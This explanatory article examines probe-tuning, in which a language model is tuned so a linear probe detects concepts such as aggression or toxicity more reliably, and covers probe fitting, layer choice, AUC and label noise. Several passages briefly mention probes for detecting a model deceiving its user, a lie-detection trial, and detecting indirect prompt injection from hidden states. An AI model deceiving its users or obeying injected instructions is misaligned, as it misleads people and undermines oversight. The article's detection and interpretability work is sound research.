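# Does probe-tuning amplify a concept the language model already represents?

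## What probe-tuning is and what it would mean to amplify a concept

Probe-tuning trains a language model so that a small classifier, called a probe, can more reliably detect some property of a text from the model's internal computations. The property might be aggression, a grammatical error or a made-up fact. Researchers usually build a probe without changing the model, by recording the numbers the model computes while it processes a text and fitting the probe to them. Probe-tuning also changes the model, so that those numbers suit the probe better. When this works, the reason is not obvious. The tuning may have strengthened a faint version of the concept that the model already had, or it may have added something the model lacked.

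### Where the question comes from

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher of ethics and AI safety, asked on the online forum LessWrong whether there was any research on "probe-tuning", a term he coined. People would annotate texts for a marker such as grammatical errors, aggression, manipulation or political bias, and training would adjust the model's weights until a probe detected that marker more reliably. He suggested first looking for the probe that already agrees best with the annotations. Tuning would then probably just "attenuate" a concept that vaguely exists in the model.

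The word "attenuate" must be a slip. To attenuate a concept is to weaken it, which would make the scores of aggressive and friendly messages more similar and lead the probe to make more mistakes. The post aims for the opposite. There would also be little point in searching for the best-matching probe only to weaken whatever it responds to. "Amplify" is the better verb, because the claim worth examining is that tuning strengthens a concept the model already has.

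No one in the thread found any research on probe-tuning, including one commenter who had searched for the term. That commenter at first mistook the proposal for regular fine-tuning, before realizing that the training signal would come from a probe on the activations. The exchange ended with advice that Leventov try it. Others have since done so under different names. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, for example, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tuned models through probes that flag fabricated names and dates.

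### Activations, probes and labels

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "genius" can differ between "Einstein was a genius" and "nice work, genius". The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models examined in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), has 32 layers, so a chat message of twenty tokens produces 640 activations. Each activation in the worked example in Bau Lab's *Tutorial* has 768 numbers, and activations in larger models have thousands.

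A linear probe turns one activation into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the total. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far an activation lies along it. Fitting a linear probe therefore means looking for a direction that separates the texts that contain the concept from the rest. The researcher runs annotated texts through the model, stores the activations, adjusts w and b so that the probabilities match the annotations as closely as possible, and then checks the result on texts the probe has not seen.

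A probe scores each token in a message, and those scores have to be combined. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages them. Obeso and colleagues give a name or date the score of its highest-scoring token. The choice matters for a concept like aggression, because one vicious word in a long, otherwise polite message barely changes the average.

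The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two aggressive messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three friendly ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The aggressive message scores higher in five of the six possible aggressive-friendly pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An AUC is only as meaningful as the annotations behind it. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had people label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that those annotators' agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also had 40 students highlight the attacking passages within comments, and their agreement was 0.53 on whole comments but only 0.41 on single tokens. A detector that marks aggression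 word by word, which is what Leventov had in mind, therefore has to learn from labels that people agree on less. In Obeso and colleagues' work, a commercial language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did the labelling by checking names and dates through web search. A human annotator gave the same label in 84% of 50 sampled cases.

### Tuning through a probe, and its neighbours

A model has billions of weights, and retraining all of them takes a lot of compute. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable part to each layer. Where a layer uses a weight matrix θ₀, the tuned layer uses θ₀ + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices whose product has the same shape as θ₀. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width (the "rank") of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the standard recipe, as *BaLoRA* (2026)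 describes it, B starts at zero. BA is then also zero, so the tuned and untuned models start out identical, and every later difference between them comes from the tuning.

In probe-tuning, the model processes an annotated text once and the probe scores each token. Training then adjusts the adapters in the layers up to the probe to reduce the difference between the scores and the annotations. Some researchers keep the probe's own parameters, w and b, constant (a fixed probe), while others train the probe and adapters together. The model does not have to generate any text during training.

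That last feature separates the method from ordinary fine-tuning, in which the training signal comes from the words the model predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning could also produce a usable classifier, by training the model to write "aggressive" or "friendly" after each message. Leventov argued that the probe should be better at finding many occurrences of a marker across a long text. This is plausible, because every token gets its own score and can have its own annotation, whereas a one-word label covers the whole message. The adapters don't have to be used for generating text. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains LoRA adapters only so that a linear layer on the last token can estimate how competent the base model is on a given input.

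Fitting a probe on an unchanged model is much more common than tuning the model through one. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on unchanged models in Gemini to catch misuse, and Kramár and colleagues' case study concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it doesn't change the model's outputs.

People also use probes to change what a model writes. In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues stop an answer as soon as a token's score passes a threshold, and replace it with an admission that the model does not know. *RAPTOR* (2026) adds a multiple of the probe's direction v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h by h + αv, to push the output towards the concept. Neither intervention changes the weights or makes the probe better at detection, which is the whole aim of probe-tuning.

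### Four things tuning might do

In an invented example, a games company wants to flag aggression in its players' chat. Moderators have labelled several thousand messages. The company fits a probe at every layer of a 32-layer model and gets the best result at layer 14, with an AUC of 0.86. It then tunes the model through a probe at that layer, and the AUC on new messages rises to 0.96. At least four changes inside the model could produce or accompany the rise.

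One is amplification in the strict sense, in which the two classes of message move further apart along the direction the company had already found. The measure is the separation d′, the distance between the mean score of aggressive messages and the mean score of friendly ones, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.86 then corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and 0.96 to about 2.5. Doubling every score would not count as amplification, because the gap and the spread would both double and d′ would still be 1.5. The separation must also be measured along the original direction. A new probe could reach an AUC of 0.96 on a new direction while the old one still gives 0.86, and that would not be amplification of anything the company had found.

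Tuning consolidates a concept when it gathers information the untuned model already has into the single direction at layer 14. Suppose the untuned model represents whether a message's words are rude and whether the speaker is being ironic. Rude words in earnest are aggressive, and so is mock politeness ("nice work, genius"), while rude words between joking friends and sincere praise are harmless. If those four combinations are equally common and the probe has no other information, every direction gives an AUC of 0.5, because neither rudeness nor irony alone predicts aggression. A slightly more complex probe that can combine the two classifies every message correctly, so the information is present even though no single direction captures it. The information could also be spread over several layers or over tokens far apart in the message.

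With repurposing, an existing direction stays much the same, but later layers start to use it differently. For example, the model might have a direction for swearing at layer 6 that it used mostly to predict the next word. After tuning, that direction is the same and separates the same messages, but layer 10 now uses it to compute the aggression score that appears at layer 14. Detecting this requires changing the activation along the swearing direction, in both the untuned and the tuned model, and checking whether the later score changes with it. A probe is not enough because it shows that information is present, and as the Bau Lab tutorial stresses, presence does not show that the model uses the information.

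Finally, construction is when tuning creates a distinction that no probe of an agreed complexity could have read from the untuned model. Suppose the company's rules count a mild jibe as aggression only if the sender has already aimed two others at the same player. An ordinary language model may well not keep this count. If linear and slightly more complex probes all fail to tell the third jibe from the first at any layer of the untuned model, and a linear probe succeeds after tuning, then the adapters have built the count. The definition limits the probe's complexity because otherwise almost nothing would qualify as construction. The chat log contains everything needed to count jibes, and a large enough probe could learn to count them itself from the untuned model's activations.

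The outcomes can also occur together. The layer-14 direction might get stronger because layer 10 has begun to use the direction for swearing, so amplification at one layer would depend on repurposing at another. Which outcome occurs may also depend on the tuning method. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning a model on the sensory associations of words. Training the model to predict ratings changed which concepts it represented well and which badly, while training in a question-and-answer format mainly reinforced what the base model already had. The study fine-tuned on outputs, and its evidence consists of correlations between word-level similarity scores, so it does not identify which direction moved. Still, the results make it hard to assume that tuning always strengthens existing representations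 or always rebuilds them.

### What depends on the answer

If the model already represents the concept, a few labels may be enough, because they only have to pick the concept out rather than teach it. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on unchanged models, using conversations that other language models had written for each class. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUC after 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed several times as many. Yet within any single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed about the same number, 7 to 11 examples for half of the eventual improvement. The concepts differed in how much examples from one kind of conversation helped with the others. Needing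 many labels may therefore mean that a concept is several loosely related things, as insults, threats and sarcasm might be for the games company, and not that the model lacks it. These counts may not carry over to probe-tuning, because they come from unchanged models and adapters have far more parameters to fit than a linear probe does.

Tuning a model through a probe can also change what the model writes and make the probe narrower. In a small trial on lie detection, *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* found that tuning improved the probe on new examples of the kind it had trained on but made it worse on other kinds. These risks are hardly worth taking if a better choice of layer, or a slightly more complex probe on the unchanged model, would recover most of the gain, but if the distinction is truly missing from the model, there may be no easier way to get it from activations.

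The answer also determines what a detector's score is evidence of. The games company need not care much as long as the right messages get flagged, but the difference matters when the probe is supposed to reveal something about the model itself, such as whether it is deceiving its user. A direction that the untuned model already computed may be some evidence of how that model processes the situation, whereas one that the adapters built from annotations may only be a good text classifier inside the model.

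There are three views on what tuning does. The first is that the concept is usually there before tuning, as a direction, and tuning strengthens it. *Activations as Features* (2025) collects findings that encourage this view, such as linear probes recovering sentiment, space and time from models not tuned for the purpose. The second is that tuning often builds a representation the model did not have, at least not in a form a simple probe could use. The third, sceptical view is that a good probe score can't establish either claim, because the probe may have learned the concept from the labels by itself. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that this criticism is common.

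## Finding the layer and direction that best match the annotations

Whether tuning has amplified a concept depends on how well a probe could already read it from the untuned model. If the games company uses a probe with an AUC of 0.75 when a better one would have reached 0.93, tuning may seem to create a representation that was there from the start. If the company tries thousands of directions on a few messages, one will match the moderators' labels by luck, and the company may wrongly conclude that the untuned model already represented the concept. A good search finds the layer and direction in the untuned model that best match the labels, then measures the match on messages not used to choose them.

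### Splitting the texts and storing the activations

The company first divides the annotated messages into training, validation and test sets. It fits directions on the training set, chooses among them on the validation set, and uses the test set once, at the end. *RAPTOR*, which fits a logistic probe at every layer, uses 60% of its texts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

All messages from a conversation belong in the same set, and preferably all messages from a player do too. Messages from the same quarrel share players, slang and a topic, so a probe trained on half of them can do well on the rest by using these shared features. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution with words, putting each in only one of its three groups.

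A stricter test excludes a whole source from training, such as the chat from another game. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language proficiency did not generalize from one collection of learners' texts to another. In *What are They Thinking?*, a single language model wrote all the examples from the same prompts, and the paper notes that its test accuracy may not reflect performance on truly new text.

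The company then runs every message through the unchanged model and stores the activations at each layer. For 5,000 messages, 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation, storing one activation per message at each layer takes 1.3 gigabytes. Storing an activation for every token takes 26 gigabytes if each message has twenty tokens. The company can then fit any number of probes to the stored activations without running the model again.

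Fitting a probe also requires choosing which tokens' activations represent a message. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole message. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum over all tokens. *What are They Thinking?* instead got better results at most layers by averaging the activations of all tokens, at least in passages of a few sentences. Averaging failed in 32-sentence stories that expressed the concept in only two sentences, because the other thirty diluted it. Comparing these methods on the validation set can settle the choice for a given kind of text. If people have labelled individual tokens, each token is a separate example and no pooling is needed,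 but all the tokens of a conversation still belong in the same data split.

Averaging also shows how much of a match can come from vocabulary alone. For the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B, *What are They Thinking?* reports 87% accuracy using averaged vectors at layer 0, before the model has combined information from different words. The last token's vector gave 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The games company should report its layer-0 result beside its best one, because a probe that barely improves on layer 0 may mostly be measuring how often swearwords appear.

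### Three ways to fit a direction

At each layer, the company looks for a direction w along which aggressive messages score high and friendly ones low. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the aggressive messages and μ₀ that of the friendly ones. The simplest candidate is the difference between them:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This is quick to compute, but it ignores how much messages with the same label differ from one another. If the length of a message strongly affects one coordinate of the activation, length adds noise to every score that uses that coordinate. The covariance-adjusted discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for this:

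w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, among messages with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives noisy coordinates less weight and cancels noise that coordinates share.

The separation d′ makes the gain visible. For any direction w,

d′ = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

The denominator of d′ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. For example, suppose activations have only two coordinates, which vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 4 and 1, and the class means differ by 2 on both. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally and gives a d′ of 8/√68, or 0.97. The discriminant divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, 16 or 1, so the less variable coordinate gets 16 times the weight. This raises d′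 to 2.06, the highest possible for any direction.

If the scores in both classes are bell-shaped with equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2). This follows from subtracting a random friendly message's score from a random aggressive one's. The difference has a mean equal to the gap between the classes and twice the variance of a single score, and the AUC is the probability that it is positive. In the two-coordinate example, the formula gives an AUC of 0.75 for the difference of means and 0.93 for the discriminant. The inverse, d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), helps near the top of the scale, where a small rise in AUC, from 0.96 to 0.98, corresponds to a larger rise in d′, from 2.5 to 2.9. The formula fails when the scores are far from bell-shaped, for example because a few messages have extreme scores. The company should then report both d′ and the AUC, since the AUC depends only on the ranking of the messages.

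In practice, the company has to estimate Σ from too few messages. A 4,096 by 4,096 covariance has more than eight million distinct entries, and with fewer messages than coordinates it has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to each entry on the diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ keeps most of the correction, while a very large λ makes Σ negligible, so the direction approaches the difference of means.

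Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this choice matters. They tried 13 values of λ, and the plain difference of means, in three models from different families. The concepts were truthfulness, with answers that the makers of the TruthfulQA test had marked true or false, and sentiment, with Yelp reviews that follow their writers' own ratings. Detection was best with λ near the average variance of a coordinate, where the AUC on new examples was between 0.96 and 0.98. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Someone who tried only the difference of means could conclude that a model barely represents a concept, although another direction in the same activations separates it almost perfectly. (For changing the model's output, directions closer to the difference of means worked better.)

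Regularized logistic regression finds a direction without estimating Σ. It adjusts w and a constant b to minimize

average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is +1 for an aggressive message and −1 for a friendly one, x is the rescaled activation, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The logarithm is large when a score strongly favours the wrong label. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and its strength λ is again a constant to choose, though not on the same scale as the λ above.

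*RAPTOR* rescales each activation coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the training texts only, to avoid leakage from the other texts. It fits a probe for each of several penalties, keeps the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation texts together. Finally, it divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which turns w into a direction for the original activations.

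### How the penalty affects stability

Without a penalty, logistic regression on activations often has no solution. In thousands of dimensions, some direction usually separates a few hundred training messages perfectly, even if the labels are random. Making w longer then always reduces the loss, so w grows without limit. Many directions separate the training messages equally well, and the one the fit approaches depends on the few messages closest to the boundary, so a slightly different sample may change the direction considerably.

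*RAPTOR* analyses the effect of the penalty in an idealized model, with normally distributed activations and a known true direction. The fitted weights have a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length s at right angles to it, which is an accident of the sample. Two probes fitted on separate samples share the first part only, so the cosine between them is roughly

a² / (a² + s²)

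A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If a and s are equal, the cosine is 0.5. If a is three times s, the cosine is 0.9. The penalty changes the ratio of a to s. A well-chosen penalty suppresses the accidental part more than the signal, which makes the probe more stable and more accurate. Beyond some point, a stronger penalty no longer improves accuracy. It pushes w towards the difference between the class means of the rescaled activations, which may be very stable but still a poor detector.

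*RAPTOR* measured stability in real models by refitting the probe 20 times, each time after dropping a random 20% of the training and validation texts. For sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm, the cosine between the refitted directions, averaged over layers, was between 0.87 and 0.98. For xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, it was between 0.73 and 0.83. These figures somewhat overstate stability for all the methods, because any two runs share about 80% of their texts, and directions from entirely separate samples would agree less.

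A stable probe direction matters more in probe-tuning than in ordinary detection. If another sample of labels would have produced a direction 60 degrees away, there is no single original direction to amplify, and a difference between the directions before and after tuning might be only sampling error. The company should refit its pre-tuning probe on each half of the conversations separately and report the cosine between the two directions along with the AUC.

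### Choosing a layer

The most direct rule is to take the layer with the highest validation AUC. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fit a discriminant at each layer on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, compare the layers on another 50 of each, and keep the remaining prompts for testing. They note that earlier studies typically chose the layer by its performance on the whole test set, which inflates the result. However, their validation set is too small to distinguish layers with similar AUCs, because the standard error with 50 examples per class is about 0.02 at a true AUC of 0.95.

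Choosing the layer with the greatest separation d′ usually leads to the same choice as AUC, and d′ better distinguishes layers whose AUCs are all close to 1. The company has to compute d′ on the validation set, because a discriminant with more coordinates than messages can separate the training classes perfectly at every layer, which would make the layers impossible to rank.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead pick the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most from the previous layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. A steep rise may indicate where the model computes much of a concept, but a probe could work better a few layers later. The scores of the negative examples may also have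 risen just as much, leaving the classes no further apart. Raw scores also depend on the size of the activations: the average toxicity score was 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticizes choosing the most accurate layer, because that layer may simply be where the example sentences differ most in surface form. It instead tracks the concept's direction from layer to layer and picks the layer where the direction settles. This is somewhat appealing for testing later whether tuning moved the direction, but a settled direction may not detect the concept well, so the validation AUC still matters.

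A probe can also use all the layers, which avoids having to choose one. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) summarize the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. They tested three versions on prompts that people had labelled for toxicity, and reported F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are really toxic with the share of toxic prompts that the probe finds. With Llama-3.2-3B, simple pooling (about 3,000 trainable parameters) reached an F1 of 73.5%, learned weights for tokens and layers (about 100,000) reached 80.5%, and a small attention network (about 35 million) reached 84.5%. Since all three versions use every layer, the improvement comes from combining the information more flexibly, not from using more layers.

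Using more layers can even make a probe worse. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks for traces of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In that paper, joining three adjacent layers lowered a linear probe's average AUC from 0.964 to 0.956. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a sensible compromise, starting with the best single layer, adding the next-ranked one only if performance improves, and breaking ties partly in favour of fewer layers.

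Comparing the all-layer probe with the best single-layer probe can also help explain what tuning does. If the all-layer probe is much better on the same messages, the relevant information is probably spread across layers, and tuning could raise the single-layer AUC by consolidating it in one layer. If the two probes do equally well, consolidation is a less likely explanation for any improvement from tuning.

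Work from 2026 gives little support for a single best layer across concepts and models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) looked for the layer that best predicts hallucinations. For one of the two token positions it tested, the median best layer was 68% of the way through the smallest Qwen3 model, 69% through the middle one and 83% through the largest. The best layer also varied with the type of question, from 58% for trivia to 83% for medicine. Its distance from the end of the model varied less across the three models, at 9 to 11 layers.

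Yet the exact layer often makes little difference. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer about 44% of the way through each model. When they later tested ten depths, that layer's average AUC over three concepts was within 0.004 of the best in every model. On a broad multilingual benchmark, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that intermediate layers beat the final one in all the language models it considered, and that choosing among the components inside a layer as well as among layers improved results further.

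These findings are consistent with each other if accuracy is close to its maximum over a wide range of layers and the best layer within that range varies. The width of the range depends on the concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, *RAPTOR* reports 77.3% accuracy at the best layer for hate speech and 74.9% on average over all layers, early ones included. For whether a factual statement is true or altered, the figures are 89.3% and 80.3%. The games company should therefore treat layer 14 as one of several reasonable choices. If several layers are equally good, there is a case for tuning at the earliest, because the adapters sit in the layers up to the probe, and fewer layers leave less room to build something new.

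### How luck inflates the best result

Say the company tries three ways of choosing tokens at each of 32 layers, which makes 96 candidates, and compares them on 100 aggressive and 100 friendly messages. Imagine that none of the candidates carries any information about aggression. The AUC of each then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.041

The highest of 96 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring candidate would therefore score about 0.60 even with no signal. With 1,000 messages of each kind, that score would fall to about 0.53.

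Real searches usually inflate accuracy less than this. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 96 candidates amount to far fewer independent ones, and chance raises the best score less when the signal is strong. *Character Information in Language Models* found that the best of twelve layers beat a layer chosen on other data by 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. *RAPTOR* chooses the penalty on validation data but the layer by test accuracy, so its best-layer figures are also somewhat inflated.

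An inflation of 0.01 hardly matters if tuning raises the AUC from 0.86 to 0.96, but it would matter in a dispute over whether an AUC of 0.58 shows a faint version of the concept. The company can avoid the inflation in both cases by fixing the layer, tokens, penalty and direction before it scores the test set. With 500 test messages per class, an AUC of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.88. If the company then tries another layer because the result was disappointing, the test set has become a second validation set, and the company needs new test messages for the final figure.

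### How errors in the labels limit the match

Mistakes in the annotations work in the other direction and make a good match look worse. Let the test set have equal numbers of aggressive and friendly messages, and let a random 10% of the labels be wrong. When the company compares a message labelled aggressive with one labelled friendly, both labels are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. In the remaining 18%, the two messages really belong to the same class, so the comparison is a coin toss. A probe with a true AUC of 0.95 gets

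0.81 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.86

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured AUC is e + (1 − 2e) × the true AUC. With 10% of the labels wrong, even a perfect probe scores 0.90.

The games company's AUC of 0.86 before tuning might therefore come from a mediocre direction and clean labels, or from an excellent direction and labels with 10% errors. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, no probe could be expected to score above 0.90 on the same test set. The tuned probe scored 0.96, so either the labels are cleaner than that or their errors follow a pattern. If the errors follow a pattern, tuning may have taught the model the moderators' habits, such as treating every swearword as aggression.

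Random errors in the training labels do less damage. They shrink the measured difference between the class means (by a fifth, if 10% of the labels are wrong) but don't change its direction on average, and the same holds for the discriminant. The company therefore needs more messages to estimate the direction accurately. Systematic errors do change the direction, and adding more labels with the same errors won't correct it.

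Disagreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how often they are wrong. If two annotators each mislabel a fraction e of a balanced set, independently of each other, their Krippendorff's alpha is about (1 − 2e)². The alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia would then mean that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, and that no detector could be expected to exceed an AUC of 0.84 against one annotator's labels. The majority vote of five annotators would be wrong about 3% of the time.

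People disagree about aggression mainly because they differ over what counts, such as an insult between friends, and not because they label carelessly. A majority vote gives such messages a consistent label but doesn't show that the minority was wrong, and the best match a probe can reach depends on whose definition the company adopts. This may partly explain why probes do worse on such concepts. *RAPTOR* reports that best-layer accuracy on human-labelled hate speech rose only from 75% in a model with 3 billion parameters to 79% in one with 70 billion, while accuracy on sentiment was about 95% in both. Ermellino and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.90 for finance and law but only in the low to mid 0.70s for implicit hate speech. Neither study separates disagreement over the labels from weakness in the representation, so these low scores don't show that the models lack the concept.

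Labels from a language model have a similar problem. In *What are They Thinking?*, a model assigned the labels, and the researchers revised its instructions until it agreed with students' labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The researchers acknowledge that some of the examples were quite subjective. If the labelling model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, the probe can match its labels by learning that mistake.

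### Candidates fixed without labels

A probe that does well on the test set hasn't merely memorized its training messages, but it may have assembled the concept itself. The model might represent swearing, sarcasm and second-person address separately, and logistic regression, with 4,096 weights to adjust, could easily combine them into a detector of aggression that the model never had. One way to address this is to use control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Another is to use the labels only to choose among directions that already exist in the model.

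Individual neurons are the simplest candidates of this kind. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training included no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 neurons had high values in positive reviews and low values in negative ones. They classified IMDb film reviews with 92.3% accuracy using only a threshold on that neuron. A classifier that used all 4,096 neurons reached 92.9%.

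This "sentiment neuron" is good evidence that the model represented the concept before anyone looked for it. The researchers used labels to find the neuron and set the threshold, but the labels did not affect which reviews activated it. This was also a favourable case, because sentiment is about the most useful thing to track when predicting product reviews. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept can lie along a direction that involves many neurons.

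Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature and has a score for every token. The games company could train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text, compute the feature scores for its messages, and see which feature's scores best match the moderators' labels.

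In a dictionary this large, a feature can match the annotations by chance. If its 131,072 features were independent and carried no information, the best AUC on 100 aggressive and 100 friendly messages would still be about 0.68. Testing on new messages would expose such an accident, but a random direction could pass that test too. If a concept strongly affects the activations, some directions in a large random collection will pick up part of it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with others that had part of the network fixed at random values or the directions kept close to a random start. On tasks such as classifying sentiment, professions and programming languages, the ordinary ones had an accuracy of 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.69. A match with a trained feature is therefore convincing only if it clearly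 beats the best match from a random dictionary of the same size.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gets its dictionary without a second network, using the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for each possible next token. In its comparison, logistic probes on a small number of these features kept 92 to 100% of the above-chance accuracy of probes on a trained autoencoder's features. Because these directions are part of the model's own weights, it is harder to argue that the search created them.

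Supervised probes still detect concepts better when labels exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88 and logistic probes reached 0.974, a gap that the paper says matches an earlier finding in language models. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared supervised probes with the best single feature in a model that predicts protein structure. For two common structures, the probe had an F1 of 0.85 on helices and 0.82 on strands, while the feature had 0.73 and 0.51.

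A close match with a single feature is strong evidence that the model already represented the concept, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. In the protein model, a probe on all the features together reached about 97% of the F1 of a probe on the original activations, so the information was present but spread over several features. It would help for the games company to report results for both the best single feature and the fitted probe. If one feature separates its test messages with an AUC of 0.84 and the fitted probe reaches 0.86, the probe added little to what that feature already captured. If the best feature reaches only 0.65, the probe may have built the concept by combining parts, or the autoencoder may have split a concept that the model represents as one.

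## The view that the concept is already there and tuning strengthens it

Some researchers think that tuning rarely gives a model anything new, because pretraining has already produced most of the useful distinctions. In their view, tuning mainly makes shallow changes to how strongly the model represents those distinctions and what it does with them. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* that tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters, the mechanistic operation of the model".

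There is good reason to expect a language model to represent a concept like anger before probe-tuning. Angry people choose different words from friendly ones, so a model that tracks anger can better predict what both will write. A few thousand labels from moderators contain very little information compared with the pretraining text, so they seem unlikely to add much.

A low-rank adapter can also exploit an existing concept with a tiny change. In the simplest case B is a single column b and A a single row a, so a layer that computed θ₀x now computes

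θ₀x + (a·x)b

Suppose a is a direction that already separates aggressive from friendly messages at layer 10, and b points along the direction the games company's probe reads at layer 14. If the layers in between mostly preserve the addition, the adapter adds the layer-10 score to the layer-14 score. If both scores have a separation d′ of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the gap between the classes doubles while the spread grows only by a factor of √2, so d′ rises to 2.12 and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93. But if the layer-14 score is a copy of the layer-10 score, errors included, the gap and the spread both double, and neither d′ nor the AUC improves. To strengthen a direction, the adapter has to add information the direction wasn't already using or cancel some of its noise, so amplification will often involve consolidation too.

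There is much more evidence that probes can read human judgements before tuning than that tuning then strengthens what the probes found.

### Human judgements in models not tuned to make them

Toxicity is a clear example, because researchers have found the concept in a model trained only to predict text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe to the last layer of GPT-2 medium, averaged over tokens. They used the Jigsaw dataset, which contains 561,808 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports over 91% for each of four models on the same dataset. But accuracy can overstate how well a probe detects toxicity when most comments are harmless. If 90% of them are, a classifier that never flags anything is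 right 90% of the time.

Lee and colleagues found better evidence in GPT-2's weights. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Several of the vectors most similar to their probe's direction make insults and swearwords more likely as the next token. Lee and colleagues then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity of the continuations, scored by an automated detector, fell from 0.45 to 0.25, so the probe had evidently found something that GPT-2 used when writing.

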